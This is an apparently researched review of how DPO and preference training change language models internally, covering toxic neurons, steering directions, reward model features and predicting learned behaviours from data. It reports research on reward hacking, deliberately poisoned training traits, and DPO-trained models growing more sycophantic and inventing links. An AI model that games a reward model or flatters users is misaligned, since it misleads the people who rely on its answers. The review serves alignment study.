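Most of the detailed evidence about DPO comes from studies of toxic text (insults, swearing and sexual abuse). Toxicity suits interpretability work because a classifier can score it automatically and much of it is visible in single words. Researchers have trained models with DPO to avoid toxic text, then searched for the weights and activations that caused the change. In 2024 the leading explanation was that a few neurons stop firing. Later work points to small shifts across almost the whole network.

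### Toxic neurons that stop firing

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2-medium, a small base model from 2019. They concentrated on its multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token position separately. The output of an MLP block is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = φ(kᵢ·x)

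The key vector kᵢ determines which residual-stream vectors x activate neuron i, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The neuron adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by its activation mᵢ, to the residual stream. GPT-2-medium has 4,096 of these neurons in each of its 24 layers.

To find toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on final-layer activations that told toxic comments from ordinary ones with 94 per cent accuracy. They then looked for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix shows which tokens it makes more likely, and the closest matches mostly promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final-layer activations during generation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text.

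The DPO training set had 24,576 response pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the chosen response was GPT-2's most likely continuation, and the rejected one came from an algorithm that pushes the model toward toxic text. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every part of the network, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. After training, however, the residual stream reached the toxic neurons with a fairly constant offset from its original value, so it matched their key vectors less well and they fired less.

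The offset came largely from neurons in earlier layers that were almost inactive. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. During DPO, most value vectors moved slightly in the direction opposite to the offset, and multiplying this change by a negative activation produced a small contribution along the offset. For example, if a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its value vector changes by −0.02 along the offset, its contribution in that direction rises by 0.002. Tens of thousands of such contributions are enough to move the residual stream.

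Lee and colleagues tested whether the toxic neurons were still intact by making a handful of them easier to activate, without retraining the model. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removed it.

### The toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

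Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation on GPT-2-medium and three larger base models, using the same response pairs. In each original model, they took the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe, set their activations to their average values after DPO, and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, this patch should reproduce most of the fall in toxicity. The patch reproduced 23.9 per cent of the fall in GPT-2-medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3.1 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

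To find the rest, they measured how much every MLP neuron adds along the toxicity direction. If w is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, neuron i adds mᵢ(vᵢ·w). The value vectors stay almost the same during DPO, so this amount changes mainly through the activation. There are four ways for it to fall:

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change that lowers toxicity |
|---|---|---|
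| toward toxicity | positive | activation falls |
| toward toxicity | negative | activation becomes more negative |
| away from toxicity | positive | activation rises |
| away from toxicity | negative | activation moves toward zero |

In the last and least obvious case, a neuron with vᵢ·w = −0.5 and an activation of −0.10 adds +0.05 to the toxicity direction. If its activation rises to −0.08, it adds only +0.04. In Llama, each of the four groups contains about a quarter of the neurons whose contribution fell. In GPT-2-medium, where 87 per cent of neurons have negative activations on average, only 6.9 per cent are toxic neurons with positive activations, the group that Lee and colleagues studied.

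Yang and colleagues then compared several interventions on the original models with DPO itself. These are average toxicity scores from a different classifier, so the GPT-2 figures differ from the earlier ones:

| Model version | GPT-2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
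| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Activations edited by 1 per cent | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

Patching all four groups lowers toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2-medium and Mistral, and slightly less in the other two models. It can lower toxicity more than DPO because it leaves out the neurons that added more to the toxicity direction after DPO than before. These made up between 42 and 48 per cent of MLP neurons, and patching only them raised toxicity above its original level in all four models.

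The four groups explain less than they appear to, because the way they are defined nearly guarantees that each shifts in the direction that lowers toxicity. A neuron enters a group only if its contribution to toxicity fell, and since its value vector hardly changed, the fall must have come from a change in its activation. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was 0.004 or less. DPO's effect on the toxicity direction looks like the small net result of a very large number of changes that mostly cancel.

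The last row of the table is a better test, because it uses no information from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues took 55 per cent of the neurons in each group, now sorted only by alignment and original activation, and changed each activation by 1 per cent in the direction that lowers toxicity. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama, and more than DPO did in the other three models. However, the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text than the DPO models' did. The experiment shows that many tiny, coordinated shifts are enough to produce an effect as large as DPO's, although DPO's own shifts are much less regular.

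### One direction or several?

Even if thousands of weights change, their combined effect on the activations could be simple. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO does little more than add one steering vector to the residual stream. Their derivation starts from the last layer. Let h be the final activation vector, and let e⁺ and e⁻ be the output-matrix vectors for a preferred and a dispreferred next token. The normalising constant of the softmax cancels, which leaves

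log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h·(e⁺ − e⁻)

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to h therefore lies along e⁺ − e⁻, and training pushes h in that direction.

This holds for one pair of tokens, but Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that it doesn't imply a common direction across different pairs. For example, preferring "Sure" to "No" and preferring "Paris" to "Rome" may give directions with little in common. For whole responses, the identity is exact only at the first token where the two responses diverge. Finding out whether DPO produces a shared shift therefore requires measurement.

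Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two general preference datasets and recorded how the final-layer activation changed for each held-out prompt. Most of the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with their average. At a cosine of 0.94, about 88 per cent of a change's squared length lies along the average direction. When they subtracted an averaged preference direction from the DPO model's activations, its scores for toxicity and preferred behaviour returned nearly to the base model's levels.

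This is good evidence for a large shared component, at least in this setting. But the cosines come from one activation vector per prompt, so they may not describe the rest of the response. Turning a base model into an assistant also probably requires some shift common to all prompts, whatever the training method. The paper's broader conclusion that DPO teaches models to behave and not to believe goes well beyond these measurements, which don't test what a model believes.

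In the toxicity experiments, a single direction accounts for a good part of DPO's effect but usually not all of it. Subtracting the probe direction achieves 94 per cent of DPO's toxicity reduction in Gemma, 70 per cent in GPT-2-medium, 63 per cent in Llama and 50 per cent in Mistral (see the table above). A better-chosen direction might achieve more. It is also doubtful that toxicity is a single direction. The three directions that Yang and colleagues extracted from the toxic neurons of GPT-2-medium corresponded roughly to strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of the value vectors pointed toward at least one of the three and away from another, so the neat division into four groups no longer held.

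*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* describes ProFS, a method that uses preference data to find a toxic subspace spanning several directions, then projects it out of the weights. ProFS needs fewer examples than DPO and tolerates noisier labels. The paper also draws theoretical and empirical connections between the two methods, but they don't necessarily produce the same network. In GPT-2-medium, DPO left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged.

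A single direction becomes less plausible when the data is more varied. Jafari and colleagues used the DPO loss to train one small set of additional attention weights on many concepts together, with the desired concept given as an input. For each concept, they compared the average activation shift with a standard steering vector, and found that the agreement varied across concepts. Where agreement was low, some other fixed direction could still exist for the concept, but the standard linear method fails to find it.

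### Which layers carry the change?

Raina and colleagues find the strongest single-direction pattern in layers 22 to 30 of a 32-layer model. Yang and colleagues also find that the toxicity reduction grows toward the later layers, though they caution that this may be partly because they trained their probe on the last layer. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, instead locates the effect in the middle, at layer 8 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B.

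Some of this disagreement may come from what each study measures. If 32 layers each added the same small offset to the residual stream, the difference between the two models would be largest after the last layer, even though no layer had changed more than any other. Lee and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2-medium, where earlier layers build up an offset that changes the activations of toxic neurons in later layers. Studies that measure differences in activations will therefore tend to identify later layers than studies that look for where the differences originate.

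Chaudhury's evidence is causal, because the experiment copies activations from the tuned model into the base model one layer at a time, but it is weak evidence about DPO. The tuned model is Meta's public Instruct release, whose post-training also included supervised fine-tuning, and the test used only 80 response pairs. Layer 8 does stand out in a regression meant to confirm the result, but its coefficient is negative, meaning that pairs for which that layer differed more showed a smaller gain. Chaudhury also reports that four components of the tuned model's activations reproduce nearly the whole effect. This doesn't establish that the change made by training is low-dimensional, because the components are of the activations and not of the change.

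### DPO and PPO on similar preferences

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classical RLHF, can train on the same kind of preference labels as DPO. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared DPO, PPO and four other methods on Llama, Qwen and SmolLM models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained a probe on each layer's last-token activations to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. DPO made the responses harder to separate in Llama and Qwen, while PPO left the probes about as accurate as before. A crosscoder comparison linked DPO's loss of separability to shared features whose directions had rotated.

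The behaviour of the models differed much less. On MT-Bench, a chat test that a judge model marks out of 10, Llama scored 6.45 after DPO and 6.23 after PPO, while Qwen scored 7.39 and 7.37. Two models can behave about equally well and still differ inside. The comparison is limited because the two methods used different versions of the dataset and all the starting models had already been post-trained. Training also changed only the attention weights, so an offset built from altered MLP value vectors, as in GPT-2-medium, could not have arisen. A drop in probe accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost anything, since the DPO loss rewards a gap in token probabilities, not a readable label at the last token.

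*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains Llama-3.1-8B both toward and away from helpful answers, combines the two weight changes into one vector, and repeats this with three random seeds. The combined vectors from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO. For harmlessness, PPO's average was 0.208. The paper gives PPO's sensitivity to noise in the reward as a possible explanation. Another likely reason is that DPO trains on the same responses in every run, whereas PPO trains on responses sampled from the model during the run. DPO's high cosine shows that its weight change is repeatable, but it is little evidence of how many directions are involved, because a complicated change can be just as repeatable as a simple one.

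### Why a lower probability may leave the ability intact

The form of the gradient helps to explain why DPO might suppress toxic text without erasing the machinery that produces it. For one response pair, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

β · σ(−M) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

where M is the pair's margin. The loss is indifferent to how the rejected response becomes less likely. Training could erase the value vectors that promote toxic words, or it could change the activations that reach those neurons so that they no longer fire. If both produce the same probabilities, they earn the same loss.

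Once the second route has begun, backpropagation tends to reinforce it. By the chain rule, the gradient for a value vector vᵢ is mᵢ·g, where g is the gradient at the residual stream. The value vector of a toxic neuron with an activation of 2 therefore receives a gradient of 2g. If a shift in earlier layers reduces the activation to 0.05, the gradient is one fortieth as large, and the value vector barely changes. The weight σ(−M) is also close to zero once the margin is large, so the pair has almost no further influence, whether or not the toxic neurons are still there. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty also contributes by discouraging large changes to any one part of the network.

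This argument makes suppression likely, but it doesn't rule out removal. A neuron that fires strongly on rejected text gets a large gradient at first, and a longer or more aggressive training run could overwrite it.

DPO also tends to lower the probability of rejected responses more than it raises that of chosen ones. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the fact that a probability cannot exceed 1. Raising the chosen response's probability from 0.5 to 1 only doubles its ratio to the rejected response's probability, while lowering the rejected response's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the ratio by 100. This limit matters less for long responses, whose total probability is far below 1 anyway, but suppression of the rejected responses still dominated in the paper's training runs. Sometimes both responses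 become less likely, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls likelihood collapse. The model then learns more about what to avoid than about what to write, because the lost probability goes to text that appears in neither response.

Lee and colleagues' restoration experiment is the most direct evidence for suppression. Wehner and Fritz (2025) provide weaker evidence in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They applied ordinary DPO to the base version of Gemma 3 1B, with a text classifier choosing the less toxic response in each pair, and the share of toxic responses fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Probes trained before DPO could still tell toxic from non-toxic responses afterwards, with an AUC of 0.87. (The AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic response above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is guessing.) New probes trained after DPO reached only 0.77.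 This may mean that some of the information became harder to read, but there was only one training run, and the new probes had fewer toxic examples to learn from. Also, a probe's success at recognising toxic text doesn't show that the model can still write it.

### Weight vectors that crowd together

Yang, Jia and colleagues link the strong suppression of rejected responses to a geometric change in the weights. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a neuron, scale it to length 1, and compute the matrix's hyperspherical energy:

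HE = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖, summed over all pairs i ≠ j

The energy is high when many vectors point in similar directions. Two vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, so each ordering of the pair adds 0.71 to the energy. At an angle of 10 degrees, they are 0.17 apart and each ordering adds 5.7. In the query and value matrices of the first two layers, SFT lowered the energy and DPO raised it. The increase was larger with a smaller β, which weakens the pull toward the starting model. The researchers interpret the increase as neurons becoming redundant, and they blame this redundancy for the repetitive, overlong answers and lost knowledge that DPO can cause.

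To test the idea, they replaced ordinary weight updates with RoPO, which rotates all the vectors in a matrix together to preserve the angles between them. On Mistral-7B, RoPO shortened the average MT-Bench response by 39 per cent compared with DPO and won more comparisons. But DPO with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and doesn't fix the angles, shortened responses by 42 per cent. Limiting how much the weights can change may therefore be enough to explain the shorter responses. RoPO won 24 per cent of comparisons and the LoRA version won 16 per cent, so preserving the angles may help with quality. The energy measurements cover only a few matrices and don't identify which features, if any, were lost.

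### From toxicity to broader preferences

The toxicity pairs that Lee and colleagues built are unusual because the chosen response is what GPT-2 would have written anyway, so nearly all the useful signal comes from the rejected response. For broader preference data, by contrast, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds across several tasks that performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and comparatively little on the quality of the rejected ones. A mechanism for avoiding certain words may therefore be only a minor part of what DPO does.

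The rejected responses are also unusually uniform. Lee and colleagues generated them by steering GPT-2 along its own toxicity probe, and Yang and colleagues reused them for the larger models. Training on data made by steering along one direction might well produce a change that looks simple along that direction. Ordinary preference pairs differ in length, tone, accuracy and formatting at once, and no single probe captures all those differences.

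Finally, base models already produce toxic text, and DPO teaches them to stop. A preference for clearer explanations or more careful reasoning may instead require text that the starting model rarely writes. The finding that toxic neurons remain intact after DPO doesn't show whether the model meets such a preference by strengthening old features or by building new ones.

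## Which features do human preferences strengthen, and can this be predicted?

Ordinary preference data reward many properties at once, and the people who collect the data may not know which ones. Researchers try to identify them by looking inside reward models or by comparing the features of chosen and rejected responses. Their results suggest that preference training strengthens many features related to style and tone, and that researchers can predict this shift from the data before training starts. Predictions about rare, specific behaviours are less reliable.

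### What do reward models respond to?

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output matrix with a single vector w. The reward is then

r = w·h + b

where h is the final activation vector at the last token and b is a constant. Only differences between rewards for the same prompt have a meaning.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) trained SAEs on six layers of a reward model built from GPT-J, an older language model with about 7 billion parameters. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's HH dataset, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Riggs and Brinkmann kept the 2,000 response pairs whose rewards differed most. They used a linear approximation to select the 300 of 32,000 features that seemed to matter most, then ablated these one at a time to measure their actual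 effect on the reward.

Many of the features were superficial. Web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward, while "You're right" and, after a "Thank you", "No problem!" raised it. In one test where "I don't know" was the intended answer, it scored below the irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. Ablating the relevant features narrowed gaps like this but usually didn't close them. Some features, such as one for staying on topic, seemed more closely related to helpfulness.

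A reader commenting on the post counted web addresses in the training data. They appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen response in 199, so penalising addresses would favour the chosen response in 83 per cent of these pairs. The reward model was also weak, and Riggs thought the assistant probably never says "Thank you. No problem!" in the training data. A language model could exploit the high reward for that phrase during RLHF, but the reward may be a poor guide to how the reward model scores ordinary answers.

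People can also study a reward model without SAEs, by reading high-scoring responses, guessing what earned the score, and testing the guess with small edits. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this approach. A language model proposes a behaviour that might explain why one response scored higher than another. A rewriting step then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both again. Across three reward models, only 35 to 38 per cent of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. An explainer trained on the results of such tests reached 38 to 48 per cent. Plausible guesses about a reward model are therefore often wrong, although some may fail the tests because the rewriting also changed something else.

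### A reward made of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM that computes its score directly from SAE features. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all later layers, and defined the reward as

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i at the last token of the response, and wᵢ is a learned weight. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter model, the SAE has 65,536 features and keeps at most 192 of them active, so every score is a sum of at most 192 terms. A feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight, and features for insults and harmful advice have negative weights.

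The feature labels are less exact than the calculations. For example, the feature that GPT-4o labelled as ethical considerations also fires on a stock closing line that invites further questions, so part of its weight may reflect a preference for polite endings.

SARM's developers then tried to change its preferences by editing a single weight. They chose a safety feature using the method in *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which compares feature activations on chosen and rejected responses. Multiplying that feature's weight by a constant raised the rewards on safety data and barely changed them on unrelated data. But rankings depend only on the differences between responses' rewards, so higher rewards don't prove that the edited model ranks safe responses above unsafe ones more often.

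Restricting the reward to SAE features didn't make it less accurate. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, while the ordinary Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 71.8. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the SAE encoder. The SAE had learned its features from general web text, so features that exist before any reward training seem to be enough for an accurate reward. However, reward training adjusted the layers below the SAE, which may have changed what some of the features represent.

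### Where does the preference form?

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the depth at which a reward model starts to favour one response. The method takes the dot product of w with the residual stream after each layer, for both responses. The "crystallisation depth" is the first point at which the difference between the two results reaches half its final value, given as a fraction of the model's depth. On about 695 pairs, the average was 0.90 to 0.93 in Skywork's model, or around layer 29 of 32. In ArmoRM, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the type of pair. The ArmoRM figures are less certain because the model combines 19 scores in proportions that depend on the prompt, and Nadaf used the average of their directions.

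The preference becomes readable along w at these depths, but the computation behind it may start much earlier. Nadaf swapped the activations of single components between the two responses. On a helpfulness pair, swapping the late MLP blocks that added most to Skywork's reward had almost no effect, while swapping the first block had the largest effect. A component's direct contribution poorly predicted the effect of swapping it, with average rank correlations of −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. However, each test used only one pair, and swapping the first block between different texts probably replaces much of the text itself, which would exaggerate the block's importance.

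Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts and added them to Skywork's residual stream. Agreement raised the reward most, followed by verbosity. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, yet both raised it by similar amounts. The six directions probably share a component, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the model rewards each concept separately.

Reward models can also reverse their preference when someone merely rephrases the text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes this to features that predict preferences well but easily become unreliable when the wording changes.

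### Does the trained model learn the intended feedback?

A language model may not learn everything that its reward measures. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, using a reward whose contents they knew exactly. Learned feedback patterns are the changes in activations that help a model score better. Human annotators had rated thousands of words from very negative to very positive, and the reward for a film review was the scaled sum of its words' ratings. The researchers trained three models of 70 to 160 million parameters on this reward with PPO. They then encoded activations from the five most changed MLP layers with SAEs and trained a probe to estimate each word's reward from the encoded activations.

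The estimates had the right sign for 76 to 82 per cent of positive words and 84 to 92 per cent of negative ones. They were much less accurate at ranking the words. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.09 for the best model and 0.02 for the worst. In one model, the estimate for "precious" was negative, although the annotators had rated the word strongly positive. The models may have learned only a rough version of the reward, or the probe may have missed the details.

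In models trained with DPO to be helpful or toxic, probes separated favoured from disfavoured text with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy. This accuracy may not result from DPO, because a base model's activations probably also distinguish toxic from harmless text, and the probes were not compared with probes on the base models. Ablating the features that GPT-4 had linked to the sentiment reward lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, but did not change the reward in the third. No later study seems to have repeated this test directly.

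### Predicting changes from the preference data

Bhalla and colleagues asked whether the data could predict the changes before training. They start from the exponential tilt, in which statistically independent properties each add their own term to a response's log-probability. If cᵢ is a classifier's score for concept i, such as honesty or bold text, and the reward is the sum of the terms log cᵢ, then

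log π∗(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) · Σᵢ log cᵢ(x,y) + K(x)

K(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. If two responses differ only in cheerfulness, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the more cheerful response by (0.9/0.3)² = 9.

The experiments use Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, in which many preference pairs don't record human choices. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data and fitted an SAE to layer 24. Because an SAE can spread one behaviour over several features, they grouped features that tend to fire together into clusters.

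Their "feature-conditioned" method also groups the response pairs by the concepts that appear in either response. Within a pair, a feature scores +1 if it fires only in the chosen response, −1 if it fires only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the features in a cluster gives the cluster's score u for that pair, and the final score is

Δ = mean u inside a group of pairs − mean u outside it

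For example, if three of a cluster's four features fire only in the chosen response and the fourth fires in both, u is 0.75. If u averages 0.30 in pairs about religion and 0.05 elsewhere, Δ is 0.25. Subtracting the average elsewhere corrects for general differences between chosen and rejected responses. For instance, chosen responses can be longer, which makes more features fire. The team kept only results with the same sign in both halves of the data.

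The "prompt-conditioned" method groups pairs by the features of their prompts. This can show whether the data reward refusing dangerous requests or refusing harmless ones. An overall count of refusals would mix the two together.

The team then ran DPO and compared the features in the model's responses before and after. The feature-conditioned scores explained 90 per cent of the variance in the observed changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-conditioned scores explained 58 per cent.

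Some of the changes were clearly undesirable. DPO made the model use more bold text, tables, emojis, horizontal rules and em dashes. Part of the data favoured complying with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so DPO seems to have weakened refusal in general. The same pattern appeared in four Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This fits the drop in Tülu 3's average safety score after DPO.

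The prompt-conditioned method found narrower changes. After DPO, the model more readily accepted a user's speculative physics, wrote more questionable fan fiction and made up more links on sensitive topics. It also became better at naming the benchmark a question came from.

### How much does the high R² show?

An R² of 0.9 is good evidence that the method predicts large, common changes, but much weaker evidence that it would predict a surprising one. DPO trains the model to favour the chosen responses, so features that are common in them ought to become more common in its output. The prediction and the outcome also use the same SAE and prompts from the same dataset.

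The clusters are not independent. If chosen responses contain more headings, lists and bold text, many clusters will rise together, and one broad shift in style could account for much of the fit. Bhalla and colleagues report that the feature-conditioned method mostly finds formatting, stock refusal phrases and an assistant-like tone. Comparing it with a predictor that uses only length and formatting would show how much the SAE adds.

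Other datasets also seem to reward a few common properties. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to describe seven preference datasets and found that a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the preference signal. In an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets, and one of these was a response of several paragraphs with headers. Because a few concepts account for so much of the signal, a method can predict most of the overall change and still miss the behaviours that developers worry about.

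Rare behaviours are harder to predict because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1 per cent of the data, too little to change the model's output noticeably. The method flagged the physics, fan fiction, link and benchmark cases, and all four increased after DPO. But they were picked for the paper as striking examples, so they don't show how often such predictions come true.

### Keeping an unwanted concept out of training

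Once developers know that the data reward an unwanted concept, they can try to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four methods.

Data filtering removes the response pairs, or only the tokens, in which the concept separates chosen from rejected. Reward shaping instead subtracts a score s for the concept, such as the value of an SAE feature:

r′ = r − λs

If bold text adds 2 points to a response's reward and has a score of 4, setting λ to 0.5 cancels the advantage. A negative λ strengthens the concept instead.

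During training, inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as cheerfulness. The instruction already makes cheerful responses likely, so making the model cheerful in general would lower the loss less. Developers leave the instruction out after training. Steering during training works the same way, but adds the concept's direction to the activations instead of an instruction to the prompt.

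To test the methods, the team poisoned 5 per cent each of the SFT and DPO data with one of five traits: talking about goblins, cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality or overconfidence. The goblin data led the model to mention goblins in about half of its responses on one set of benchmarks. All four methods could substantially reduce a trait, but filtering tokens worked less well for broad traits such as formality, which is not confined to particular words. The test favoured the methods, though, because the researchers knew which trait to look for and could generate examples of it.

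The formatting experiment was more realistic. The team targeted one kind of formatting at a time and measured recovery, which is how far its use returned to the level before DPO. For instance, if bold text appears in 20 per cent of responses after SFT, 60 per cent after DPO and 30 per cent with the intervention, the recovery is 75 per cent. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall and mostly preserved benchmark accuracy.

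Reducing one kind of formatting usually reduced the others. For example, a linear probe for bold text seemed to detect formatting in general. Intervening on SAE features was more selective but reduced formatting less overall, possibly because the SAE had split bold text into several features and the intervention covered only some of them.

Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering the chosen responses made the refusal direction less effective in the trained model, which suggests that training had partly compensated for the steering. Adding the refusal direction on the rejected responses, where the data penalised refusals, worked better.

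The methods did much worse on the four rare behaviours. Even with the best method for each, only invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount. Filtering out the questionable fan fiction didn't stop DPO from increasing it, perhaps because the SFT data contained many more examples and other DPO pairs rewarded fan fiction in general. Reward shaping brought sycophancy back to roughly its level after SFT, which was already high. Stronger shaping lowered benchmark accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. By contrast, reward shaping easily made the model more playful, though it lowered accuracy somewhat. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that a concept is hard to control when the data contain few examples of it or when it is tied to other concepts.

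Developers can also correct the reward model itself. RewardExplainer added superficial features to rejected responses and retrained reward models on the result, so that those features no longer signalled a better answer. The retrained models did better on tests of reward hacking, in which a response earns a high score without being good.

### Style as a stand-in for quality

If preferred responses often share a style, a model can lower its preference loss by adopting that style without changing its content. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, examined this using a method called Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning. They froze two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and trained a small adapter at one layer. For each token, the adapter chooses which SAE features to strengthen or weaken, and the SAE's decoder turns these choices into a vector that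 the method adds to the residual stream. Despite the method's name, they trained the adapter with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no starting model for comparison.

They used a language model to sort the SAE features by their descriptions into style features, such as punctuation and lists, and "alignment" features, such as honesty and safety. The adapter raised the share of style features among active features by 155 per cent in the 2-billion-parameter model and 256 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter model. The share of alignment features fell by 44 and 54 per cent. To see which changes mattered, the team then switched off the adapter's control over each group:

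| Preference loss | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both groups switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the smaller model, switching off the style features undid 58 per cent of the adapter's improvement, while switching off the alignment features undid 1 per cent. In the larger model, the figures were 21 and 6 per cent, and more than half of the improvement remained with both groups off. Style features thus help to lower the preference loss, but the larger model can largely do without them, since a new adapter reached nearly the same loss when they were unavailable.

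The experiment may exaggerate the role of style in ordinary preference training. The adapter lowered the loss on existing responses but made the model's own responses far worse. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and its score on school mathematics fell from 75.7 to zero. The same model scored 77.8 in mathematics when all its weights were trained with SimPO, so ordinary training must have reached a different solution. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter without style features, the win rate recovered only to 5.6 per cent, which suggests that style features caused some of the damage but not most.

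## How much of a network does each training stage change?

A small change in a network can produce a large change in behaviour. Reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's stored weights unchanged and still triple its score on competition mathematics. Estimates of how much the network changes differ depending on whether researchers measure weights, output probabilities, activations or the connections between components.

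### How many weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. In ten models trained with PPO, GRPO, DPO and four related methods, between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged. For Tülu 3's DPO stage, the figure was 81.4 per cent at 8 billion parameters and 95.2 per cent at 70 billion. SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. Reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every weight matrix, so the changes were spread across the layers.

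Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the training data, because a model needs only small adjustments when it trains on text it is already likely to write. SFT on a model's own filtered answers left 91 per cent of weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7 per cent unchanged. The KL penalty made little difference, as GRPO left 69.8 per cent of weights unchanged with it and 68.8 per cent without it.

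### Rounding hides small changes

Most of these figures depend on the number format used to store the weights. Developers usually use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears in rounding. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. With a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one training step moves it by about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction. The optimiser keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which these small steps add up.

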